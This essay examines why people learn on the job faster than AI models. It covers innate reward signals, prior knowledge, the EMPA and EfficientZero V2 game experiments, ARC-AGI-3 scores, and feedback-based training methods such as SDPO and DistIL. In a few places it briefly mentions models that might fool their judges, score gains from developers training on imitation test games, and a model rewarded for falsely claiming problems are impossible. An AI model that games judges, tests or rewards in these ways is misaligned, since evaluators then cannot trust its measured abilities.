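The feedback that people learn from may also come from inside the brain. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, presented this idea to Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He suspects that evolution built many specific loss and reward functions, which train different brain areas at different stages of development. AI developers prefer simple ones, such as the error in predicting the next token. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he writes that AI research has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but has barely explored which signals should drive learning.

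He relies on a theory from Steven Byrnes to explain how evolved rewards could apply to things our ancestors never encountered. Older parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, produce innate reactions, such as flinching when something small and dark runs towards the body. Other areas learn to predict those reactions using everything the person knows. After a few frights, the word "spider" alone can set off the prediction. The same process could attach an innate sense of shame to the thought of an expert's disapproval, even though evolution did not produce a specific reaction to experts. The analyst might feel some of that shame when she imagines her manager reading a muddled first page, which would give her a reason to rewrite it before anyone else sees it.

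The theory fits the small size of the human genome. A reward function can be very short, as Patel pointed out, so evolution could have passed on a thousand of them without specifying the brain's connections. There is also some anatomical evidence from surveys of the mouse brain, which have found many more unusual cell types in the regions that produce innate reactions than in the cortex. Marblestone argues that innate circuits need distinctive cells so that the right neurons connect, while a general learning system can repeat the same few types. But those regions also control things like hunger and body temperature, and the variety of cells doesn't show that the regions' signals make learning faster. Marblestone calls the idea a hunch and says that neuroscientists would need to map an entire mouse brain to test it.

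Byrnes doubts that people's reward functions explain why they can do many things language models can't, such as founding and running innovative companies. He thinks a quite simple reward function would be enough for an AI far more capable than people.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Byrnes's claim is about how capable a system could become and Marblestone's is about how quickly it would learn. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, became superhuman at chess with a reward that recorded only wins, draws and losses, but it needed tens of millions of games against itself. A simple reward can therefore be enough for great skill and still make learning slow. Marblestone would need evidence that a learner given richer rewards, but otherwise identical, needs much less experience, and neither the theory nor the cell surveys provide it.

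### Feedback that a learner gives itself

It isn't obvious that a signal from inside the learner should count as feedback. Like feedback, the analyst's unease about her draft helps her judge how her attempt is going. But her manager didn't supply it, and another employee given the same notes might not feel it.

Information theory implies that thinking about a note can't add information about what the manager wants. It can only bring out what the note implies when combined with what the learner already knew. When the analyst reviews her own work, she makes better use of information she already has, so the review is part of her learning algorithm. Her innate sense of shame contains information about what helped her ancestors get on with other people. She had that information before she took the job, so it is a form of prior knowledge.

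It therefore seems best to use "feedback" only for what reaches the learner from outside. Under that definition, Marblestone's hypothesis gives little support to the view that models learn slowly because evaluators give them too little feedback. It suggests that models lack something built in, which a developer could add once and copy into every model. More detailed comments from managers, by contrast, would have to be provided for each job.

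### People also get poor feedback

The main objection to the feedback view is that people often learn from poor feedback. Patel gave Karpathy the example of a woman who starts a business and finds out ten years later whether it has succeeded. She has learned a great deal by then, and it can't have come from the one bit of information at the end. Much office work is similar on a smaller scale. A client may never mention whether a memo was useful, and a manager's "looks fine" is hard to interpret.

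Defenders of the feedback view can reply that the final result is only a small part of the information the founder receives. Customers complain, suppliers raise their prices, and employees explain why they are leaving. The founder can compare each event with what she expected. An AI agent in the same company could read many of the same emails, but training on final outcomes would use almost none of their content.

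People also learn poorly from poor feedback, as we would expect if weak feedback were the limit. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that experts develop reliable intuition only if their work has regular patterns and gives them enough chances to learn them. Firefighters often have these conditions, but stock pickers generally don't, and decades of experience do little for their judgement.

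These replies only partly answer the objection. The founder still has to notice that a complaint matters, connect it with a decision she made months earlier and remember the lesson. Forwarding the same emails to a model would not give it these abilities. People may also learn more from bare rewards than simple learning algorithms do. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) questions the standard models of how people learn from rewards, which summarise the past in a few running values. If people remember more of the past than these models assume, they can learn more from the same sequence of rewards.

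The objection rules out the most extreme version of the view, in which people are ahead only because they receive more information. It leaves open a moderate version, in which models could learn much faster from better feedback, even if people would keep some lead when both had little information.

### What should happen if feedback is the limit

If weak feedback is the limit, giving an unchanged learner richer feedback should close most of the gap with people. Researchers could test this by teaching one job to three copies of a model. One copy would get a pass/fail mark for each attempt, another a mark for each step, and the third a written comment with the chance to ask a question. The researchers would then count the attempts each copy needed before it did the job well on new cases, in a fresh session with no notes. The copy with comments should need only a few times as many attempts as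 a person if feedback is the limit, and far more if the algorithm is.

A test of better feedback with an unchanged algorithm has to define "unchanged" carefully, because the standard training procedure has no way to use written comments. A fair test could keep the model and the rule for updating its weights fixed, and use the comments only to determine what the model trains on. In self-distillation, for example, the model reads a comment and can then produce improved behaviour for its own training. Researchers would also have to check the comments for accuracy, or the test might measure how easily the model can fool its judge.

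If weak feedback is the limit, a person who learned an unfamiliar task from pass/fail marks alone, with nobody to ask and no colleagues to watch, should lose most of the usual human advantage. A user's thumbs-up carries little more information than a pass/fail mark. A new employee who got nothing else from her manager would probably still be making the same mistake a month later, such as opening her memos with interest rates.

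## Prior knowledge as a third explanation, and tests that give people and machines the same feedback

A third explanation of why people learn quickly at work is that they already know most of what a correction is about. The 2026 online essay about dissolving the sample-efficiency gap argues that the most lopsided comparisons are between a person with decades of experience and a network that starts from random weights. On this view, a learner's speed comes largely from prior knowledge, and a correction only has to pick out an idea the learner already has. For example, a child who hears "zebra" while someone points at a striped animal only has to attach a new word to a kind of thing she can already recognise.

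In the memo example, the note "Lead with the number the client asked for" left about ten possible places for the figure. If all ten seem equally likely, the learner still lacks 3.3 bits of information. An analyst who has read many memos might give the first sentence a 90% chance and divide the rest equally among the other nine places. She lacks only about 0.8 bits, although she received the same note and uses the same learning algorithm. An observer who ignored her prior knowledge could easily conclude that she had received richer feedback or had a better algorithm.

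Researchers can test the effect of prior knowledge by changing only what a model learns beforehand. Before ordinary training, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 160 million tokens of patterns that simple rules had generated on a grid. The patterns contained no words, and the model had to infer a new rule for each one. It then learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without this preparation. So useful prior knowledge doesn't have to consist of facts. But the gain is tiny compared with the gap in sample efficiency between humans and models, which researchers measure in thousands.

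A lack of prior knowledge also can't explain the second half of the memo example, in which the AI system went back to interest rates a month later. The system had corrected its first draft within seconds, so it must already have had the idea that the manager wanted. The essay itself accepts that continual learning still needs new methods. Prior knowledge better explains how quickly a learner picks something up than how long the learner retains it, and most of the evidence for it comes from video games that take minutes to learn.

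### Taking familiar cues away from people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that each changed the game's appearance or controls to remove one kind of familiar cue. The feedback and the shortest route to the door stayed the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions about the goal.

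| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Background textures hide platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Dangerous things look pleasant and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 minutes |
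| Textures hide platforms and ladders, and no two of them look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues about objects are missing | about 20 minutes |

Two general assumptions, that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike, helped players more than knowing that keys open doors. Without any of the visual cues, players died 40 times on average instead of about three, and their movements became almost random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Many others gave up, so the 20-minute average may understate the difficulty.

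These players had ordinary human brains, so a good learning algorithm was not enough to make them fast. But the experiment doesn't show that prior knowledge explains most of the gap between people and machines. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the familiar pictures and 6,500 without them. A reinforcement learning agent that sought out novelty needed about four million either way, because it had no prior knowledge of the pictured objects. Removing the pictures therefore reduced people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600.

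The people still knew a lot, for instance that things fall and that a game has a goal. Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys in the larger game, and then struggled to finish it themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. It is unclear how much of the remaining factor of 600 comes from such knowledge. The agent dates from 2018, and later algorithms learn from much less play.

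Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and scored almost four times as much. An analyst could make the same mistake by assuming her new manager wants what the last one wanted.

### Giving a program human-like assumptions

The reverse experiment is to give a machine some of what people know. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues did this with a program called EMPA in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen, where they are and what happens when they collide, so it doesn't have to interpret pixels. Its built-in assumptions are that objects of one kind behave alike, that objects affect each other only by touching, and that a player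 wins or loses when no objects of some kind are left.

EMPA learns a game by looking for a description of the rules that would explain what it has seen. It compares candidates using Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

Here θ is a candidate description, s is the sequence of game states and a is the sequence of actions. The term p(θ) is how likely the description seemed beforehand, which is the same for every candidate, and p(s | θ, a) is how likely the observed states would be if that description were true.

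A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions, so picking one out takes about 125 bits. A pass/fail mark provides an average of 0.08 bits when 1% of attempts pass, so this would take over 1,500 marks. EMPA can learn much faster because it also learns from collisions, which its assumptions make as useful as a detailed comment. If the player's block picks up a green block on contact, for example, EMPA can discard every description in which green blocks are deadly or immovable.

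EMPA also looks for informative events by planning contact between kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch. To win, it simulates sequences of moves under the most probable rules, giving credit for intermediate goals such as reaching a key.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, each with four to six levels. Everyone saw plain coloured blocks, with the colours shuffled so that red didn't always mean danger. They measured learning efficiency as

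κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the 90. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In the game Bait, players must push boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two and didn't finish the rest within a million.

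Defenders of the prior-knowledge view conclude that people may have a fairly ordinary learning algorithm and very good assumptions. Byrnes, who thinks the brain uses a much better algorithm, objects that EMPA isn't a deep learning system and so can't explain why deep learning is inefficient. His objection has some merit, because EMPA differs from DDQN in how it learns as well as in what it assumes. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with mostly random moves, it failed to win many of the games, about as often as DDQN did, even though it still had its good assumptions.

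EMPA also had the advantage of describing rules in the same language that the designers had used to write the games, so it was unlikely to meet a rule it couldn't express. No new employee has this advantage, and many office rules have never been written down in any language. The researchers leave open whether EMPA's approach would work where its language matches the rules less closely.

### Two hours of Atari

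A program can also learn quickly without being given knowledge about objects or goals. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, tested one on 26 Atari games, starting afresh on each and allowing it 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. They reported each score as

(program's score − random player's score) / (human score − random player's score)

so that 1 means human level. The median was 1.29 and the mean was 2.43. The mean is misleading, because more than half of it comes from just three games: Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix.

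The program beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. In Asterix it scored 61,810, compared with 8,503 for people. In Private Eye, a detective game, it scored about 100, compared with almost 70,000 for people, and in Freeway it scored zero. According to the online essay, the program tends to win games that reward quick reactions and give points often, but does badly where points are rare and a player has to explore for a long time to find any.

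People have an advantage in Private Eye because they know what a detective does. That fits the prior-knowledge view, but the results also fit the feedback view, since the program learned well when the score changed often and badly when it rarely did. A player who suspects what the goal is can do without points for a while, so knowledge matters most when feedback is scarce, which makes the two views hard to separate here.

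An existing algorithm reached human level on most of these games after two hours of play, using the same screens and scores as people but without their knowledge of the world. This is evidence against the strongest form of the algorithm view. However, the algorithm reached that level by practising in simulations it generated itself, and whether that counts as additional experience is disputed.

### Whether imagined games count as experience

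EfficientZero V2 first compresses the screen image into a short list of numbers. One part of its network predicts how each possible action will change those numbers and what reward will follow. Other parts suggest promising actions and estimate how good a position is. Before each real move, the program samples up to eight actions and simulates 16 steps, concentrating on the actions that look best. It makes the best move it finds and trains the network to suggest such moves in future. It also searches old positions again with its latest predictions, so it can learn something new from old games.

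After each real step, the program draws 256 earlier positions from memory and searches each again. With these settings, it imagines at least 4,000 steps for every real one. At the speed of real play, the steps it imagines for two hours of real play would take about ten months without a break.

Byrnes thinks comparisons with people should include this imagined play. Even if AlphaZero needed only 100 of its 40 million games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. He also points out that a person replaying yesterday's meeting is paying little attention to today's, so mental rehearsal mostly replaces fresh experience.

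The online essay counts only real interactions, because a learner often can't get more of them. A participant in the discussion suggested that people might also rehearse unconsciously and far faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) suggests that some rehearsal happens during dreams or quiet rest, but a person could hardly fit ten months of Atari play into one night of dreaming.

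The right count depends on its purpose. A forecast of learning on the job should count real corrections, because a manager can write only a few notes while a computer can rehearse all night. If a system could rehearse a user's work in simulation, one note might be enough. Byrnes's count is fairer for judging whether the brain has a better learning algorithm, because it includes all the practice a learner uses to reach a given skill. By that count, EfficientZero V2 is still far less efficient than people, though it also started with far less knowledge.

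### Games that come without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of machine intelligence, created ARC-AGI-3 to compare how efficiently people and AI systems learn something new. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's competition, the foundation hoped the test would allow the first formal comparison of the two. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from earlier ones.

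The designers tried to limit the advantage of prior knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents with goals (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). But the experiments by Dubey and colleagues suggest that people benefit most from basic ideas about objects, so removing cultural knowledge makes the comparison fairer but not equal.

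The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each completed level it is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the human baseline. The Foundation's paper places the square outside the bracket, but its text gives the same 115% limit as *VISTA* (2026), which describes a visual aid for models and uses the official scoring program. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the system has completed.

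The Foundation had ten members of the public play each game for the first time. For each level, it ranked the players who finished by how many actions they took and used the middle player's count as the baseline. A game qualified for the test if at least two of the ten completed every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten players completed each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

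*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the test counts only actions in the game, however long a system reasons between them. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that works out a game's rules and writes them as a program. An agent could test plans inside such a program any number of times without losing points. The scoring is therefore in effect consistent with the essay's position in the dispute about imagined experience.

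### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

When the Foundation released the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. These scores come from 55 games that the Foundation keeps private. The Foundation normally stops a system that has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline, so any level a system completes should earn at least 4%. With a total of 0.50%, Opus 4.6 therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels by weight, which means its main problem was that it rarely finished a level.

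In July, ARC Prize reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, it reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. A harness is the software around a model that determines what input the model receives and which of its notes are kept.

Because the formula squares efficiency, these scores are not percentages of human ability. Astra's 62.7% could mean that it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline on every level, or that it matched people on most levels and failed the rest. Later work is hard to compare with these results. *VISTA* and *Schema*, for example, use the 25 public games, which are easier and which the Foundation doesn't accept as a measure of progress.

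The rise could mean that models have become better at learning within a session, or that developers have trained them on similar games. The Foundation took the second possibility seriously from the start, warning in its paper that a developer could generate many imitation games and raise a model's score without improving it at anything else. The Foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or on purpose. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard code for colours, although nobody had told it the code or named the test.

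Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising them, but the model can still benefit from practice on similar games. Developers don't publish their training data in enough detail for outsiders to check whether a model has had such practice. A jump from under 1% to over 60% in six months could come from developers targeting the test. It could also come from a general improvement, because a model scores close to zero until it can work out the goal of a game, and may then finish most of the levels.

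Better handling of information within a session could account for some of the rise. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% on the same day with another, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model had the same weights and was playing the same kind of games, so neither new training nor richer feedback can explain the 37-point difference. Similarly, in March, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone on a variant of one public game and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had designed around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

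The models may also struggle partly because they don't see the games properly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning. The Foundation's paper disagrees, because Opus 4.6 succeeded with the Duke harness when given the grid in the same form. That one success shows that a model can read some of the games well enough, but not that it reads all of them as easily as a person looking at coloured shapes.

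Scores for each level could help distinguish better learning from prior practice. A model that had practised on imitation games might play efficiently from the first level, because it would recognise the type of game. A model that learned during the game should start clumsily and catch up with people as the same rules recur in later levels. The Foundation could also follow Dubey and colleagues by breaking the conventions that imitation games are likely to share. If a model's efficiency then fell much further than people's, practice probably explained much of its earlier score.

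Practice on similar games isn't necessarily cheating, however, since many of the people tested at the Foundation's centre had probably played video games since childhood. A model that has practised on thousands of invented games may have learned how to explore an unfamiliar one, which would make it a faster learner, at least of games. That would help with a client memo only if the skill carried over to work unlike games, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

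### What equal feedback can and cannot separate

Giving people and machines the same feedback can show that a shortage of feedback isn't the whole problem. Opus 4.6 and the members of the public saw the results of their own actions in the same games, yet the model finished very few levels. Richer feedback might still have helped it, but people managed without that, so they must have had something the model lacked.

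If people learn faster than a machine from the same feedback, researchers still can't tell whether people have a better learning algorithm or more prior knowledge. To separate the two, they would have to give both the same prior knowledge, but nobody can reset an adult's brain to random connections or give a model a human childhood.

Researchers can separate the effects of prior knowledge and the learning procedure in models. They could take two copies of one model, train only one on the general conventions of client memos, and then train both on the same notes from the manager, using the same weight-update procedure. If the copy that had learned the conventions needed far fewer notes, knowledge would be the reason. They could then keep the knowledge fixed and change the procedure. Nobody can copy a person, so any figure for how much of the human lead comes from knowledge will remain an estimate.

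Such an experiment should also test both copies again a month later, after unrelated work. Dubey and colleagues let each person finish their game only once, and ARC-AGI-3 scores only a player's first encounter with each game. A learner could do very well on either test and still repeat an old mistake a month later, such as opening a memo with a page on interest rates.

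## Experiments that give the same model richer feedback

Researchers can test the feedback view by improving one model's feedback and counting how many attempts it then needs. Several groups have run such experiments since late 2025, mostly in programming, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a program can check the final answer.

These experiments could rarely change the feedback alone, because they also needed a way to turn written feedback into a weight update. One way is self-distillation, which trains a model that hasn't seen the feedback to match the outputs of the same model when it has.

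### From an error message to a weight update

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model first answers a question, for instance by writing a program. Software runs the program and returns feedback, such as a message that line 73 divided by zero on a certain input. The model then rereads its answer with the message in its context and, without writing a new answer, recalculates how likely every possible next token is at each position. These revised probabilities serve as the teacher. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the message, the student's, move towards the teacher's.

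In one of the paper's examples, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes "range(1, n + 1)", which in Python includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model scores its answer again, most of the probabilities barely change, but "+ 1" becomes much less likely. Nobody showed it a corrected function or told it where the problem was. This is much like the manager's note about the memo, because the first answer was reasonable and the comment added a preference.

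The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ sg[π_θ(· | x, f, y₍<t₎)] )

Here x is the question, f is the feedback and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. π_θ stands for the probabilities that a model with weights θ gives to the possible next tokens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The "sg" marks the teacher's probabilities as fixed during the update. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

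The usual comparison is with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for RLVR. GRPO has the model make a group of attempts at each question and gives attempt i the credit

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the group)

If two of eight attempts pass, every token in those two gets +0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every token gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. SDPO instead gives separate credit to each possible token v at each position:

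Aₜ(v) = log [ π_θ(v | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π_θ(v | x, y₍<t₎) ]

If "+ 1" had a probability of 90% before the comment and 10% after it, its credit is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. A token whose probability stays the same gets zero credit. The credit assignment therefore comes from the model's own ability to understand a comment in context.

Re-scoring takes little time because the computer can process all the tokens of an existing answer in parallel. But when the teacher changed as fast as the student, the model's accuracy on programming problems peaked at about 36% and training eventually broke down. The researchers therefore used a slowly changing average of the model's weights as the teacher. A teacher with fixed weights did almost as well.

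### Fewer attempts on programming problems

The main test used Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about eight billion parameters, on 131 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench v6 benchmark. The model solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO and 48.8% after training with SDPO. SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

Even a quarter of the attempts is a lot by human standards. Each step of SDPO training used 32 problems and eight attempts at each, so 80 steps come to 20,480 attempts, or about 156 per problem. A quarter of that is about 40 per problem, and a person who had seen 40 error messages about one program would usually have fixed it or given up.

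Attempts during training were graded on a random half of the tests used for the final scores, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of problems for evaluation. The results therefore seem to measure how well the model learned these particular problems. That makes them weaker evidence about programming in general, but they are still relevant to learning on the job, which also involves getting better at a particular set of tasks.

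The benefit depended on the size of the model. SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and much better on the larger ones. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family, it was worse. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at learning in context, which makes them better teachers. Every model received the same kind of error messages, so their value depended on how well the model could use them, as the prior-knowledge view would predict. This suggests that results with eight-billion-parameter models may understate how much the largest models could gain, though none of these papers tested models of that size.

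The researchers also varied what the teacher was given. After 60 steps, the model scored 39.9% when the teacher got only error messages and similar output, 42.6% when it got only a successful attempt by the same model (if there was one), and 48.3% when it got both. Adding the original failed attempt to both lowered the score to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to stay close to that attempt.

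Error messages alone therefore did no better than GRPO, which reached 41.2% after 80 steps. This may be because an error message often shows where a program crashed without revealing that the whole approach was wrong. A successful attempt shows another approach, but not why the first one failed. SDPO's advantage on these problems came from combining error messages with successful attempts.

### A better algorithm with only marks

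SDPO can also learn from pass/fail marks without written feedback. If one attempt at a question passes and another fails, the teacher is given the successful attempt while re-scoring the failed one. GRPO uses the same two attempts and marks, but only to make the first attempt more likely and the second less likely, without comparing them to locate the error in the second.

Hübotter and colleagues tested this on university-level science questions and on tasks that required choosing the right software tool. They used Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct, an open model of similar size. On questions that had not been in training, average accuracy was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO. Since both algorithms had the same information, the difference is evidence that GRPO, the standard algorithm, doesn't use some of the information in the marks.

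The gain was uneven. Olmo's accuracy on chemistry after five hours of training was 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO, though GRPO reached 67.7% when the researchers chose its settings separately for each subject. In biology, SDPO did worse than GRPO with both models. SDPO's answers were on average a third as long as GRPO's, which often repeated earlier reasoning. One GRPO answer repeated the same calculation four times.

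### One hard problem at a time

SDPO can start learning from the first error message, whereas GRPO needs a success before it can improve. To test this, Hübotter and colleagues chose 19 hard programming problems and had Qwen3-8B work on each separately, with up to 2,750 attempts per problem and a weight update after every 16.

The experiment compared SDPO with two methods that left the model's weights unchanged. In one, the model kept making fresh attempts. In the other, it received the feedback from its earlier attempts in its context, with the oldest messages dropped when the context was full. On the nine hardest problems, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for fresh attempts and 35.6% for feedback in context. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative to reach a 22% chance of success.

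The threefold reduction applies only to that point on the curve. Averaged over the nine hardest problems, SDPO needed 1,739 attempts and fresh sampling needed 2,180, so SDPO needed about 20% fewer. These averages count an unsuccessful run as 2,750 attempts, which understates the difference on problems that fresh sampling never solved. On individual problems, SDPO needed anywhere from 13.6 times fewer attempts than fresh sampling to twice as many.

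The comparison with feedback in context is the most useful for separating the two views, because the model had feedback from the same source either way. It did better when that feedback changed its weights than when the messages only accumulated in its context. So on these problems, rich feedback was not enough without a procedure that could build on hundreds of messages. The initial teacher was also very weak. With one round of feedback in view, all its attempts failed on most of these problems, yet its small corrections added up to a solution over many updates.

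### Critiques from a larger model

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used written critiques instead of error messages. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a question, received a critique from a much larger model with 235 billion parameters, and tried again. In the final test it had one attempt and no critique, so it could improve only by retaining what it had learned from earlier exchanges.

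Their first method trains the model to give its improved second answer straight away. It weights each second answer y₁ by

A = R(y₁) − (average reward of the first answers)

where R is the reward. The comparison with first answers matters. If the critiques are so good that every second answer is right, comparing the second answers with one another would give each of them zero credit, although the model still gets the question wrong on its first try. Their other method trains the model to predict what the critique will say. The researchers suggest that this teaches it to recognise features of a bad answer even when it rarely produces a good one.

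The baselines in the table below are ordinary GRPO and a two-turn version, which also lets the model read the critique and try again but has no special step for carrying what the model learns over to its first answers. The figures are percentages correct on the first try, except for story writing, which is scored out of ten.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Two-turn GRPO | Trained on second answers | Trained to predict critiques |
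|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (grid puzzle) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after training on one set of problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench story writing | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are large on puzzles but only two to four percentage points on mathematics. The puzzles' training and test questions are very similar, so a critique of one applies to the next. Some critiques also helped the learner when it was stuck on a bad strategy, such as claiming that every problem was impossible. A model that is occasionally rewarded for that claim has little incentive to stop making it, but a critique can point out that a solution exists.

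The judge is almost thirty times larger than the learner, which makes the results harder to interpret. Its critiques can contain knowledge that the learner lacks, including most of the solution, so some of the improvement may come from copying that knowledge rather than from receiving the same judgement in more detail. The setup is still realistic, since a manager usually knows more about the job than a new employee.

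### Comments that added little

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu et al., 2025) controlled for this problem by using the same judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, for both kinds of feedback. The judge wrote a comment on each answer and then scored the answer. GRPO learned from the scores, while the new method, called a feedback-conditional policy, learned from the comments.

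It learns in an unusual way. Training puts the comment before the question and teaches the model to produce the answer that received it, whether the comment is good or bad. When someone later wants a good answer, they put praise in front of the question, for instance "accurate and clear". The model then generates and trains on new answers, each with a fresh comment. Formally, the target is

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o)

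where o is the answer, x is the question and c is the comment. The original model's probability for an answer, π_ref, is multiplied by the chance that the judge would make that comment about it.

On five mathematics tests, the new method averaged 38.7% and GRPO 38.4%, effectively a tie. The model clearly distinguished praise from criticism. On one test, it scored 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained a comment calling the answer incoherent. But many comments were too general to help with a particular mistake. "Correct and clear," for example, adds little useful information to a high score. When the researchers replaced professional-style reviews with vaguer comments like ordinary users', accuracy in their standard setup fell from 35.3% to 32.8%.

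Comments about style caused another problem. Requests for concise answers led the model to write short ones, which drew approving comments that made the next answers even shorter. The researchers had to remove comments about length to keep training stable. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model trained to follow critiques may also follow wrong ones.

Feedback Descent, Stanford AI Lab's method of revising text in response to comments, also had mixed results. In the lab's search for drug molecules, it needed 3.8 times fewer docking calls (simulations of how well a molecule fits a protein) than a reinforcement-learning baseline. But when Song and colleagues tried the method on Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, it scored 5.5%, slightly less than the untrained model. On story writing it scored 8.25 out of ten, well above GRPO. Because the method doesn't change the model's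 weights, it can improve a text but can't teach the model a new skill.

### A partial replication, and a flaw in the method

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), at the University of Southern California, repeated some of the SDPO experiments in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. They trained Qwen3-8B on the same programming benchmark with the published SDPO settings and got 46.7% with SDPO and 40.5% with GRPO, close to the original 48.8% and 41.2%. Their GRPO figures on the science questions match the earlier paper's to the decimal, so they probably reused those figures rather than fully replicating the comparison. They also found that SDPO became erratic in longer runs. On biology questions, the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right fell sharply after about 100 steps.

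Agrawal and colleagues also proved that SDPO can make a model worse even when the teacher is better than the student. SDPO responds to the ratio between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and this ratio can be a poor guide to which answers are good. For example, suppose there are three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

- The student chooses them 10%, 45% and 45% of the time, for an average reward of 0.325.
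- The teacher chooses them 50%, 0.1% and 49.9% of the time, for an average of about 0.50.

The student chooses the mediocre answer 450 times as often as the teacher does, so an idealised SDPO update sharply lowers that answer's probability, and much of the difference goes to the worst answer. If each new probability is proportional to (student)^0.9 × (teacher)^0.1, the student gives the answers probabilities of about 14%, 30% and 56%, and its average reward falls to 0.29. Moving each probability a tenth of the way towards the teacher's would instead raise the average to 0.34.

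Their alternative, DistIL (distributional imitation learning), moves the student's probabilities directly towards the teacher's in this second way, in the idealised case. It also gives an early token some of the credit or blame for disagreements later in the answer. SDPO scores each token only by the disagreement at that point, so it can miss an early decision that causes problems much later. DistIL scored 48.2% on the programming problems, 1.5 points above the group's own SDPO result. After five hours on the science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO.

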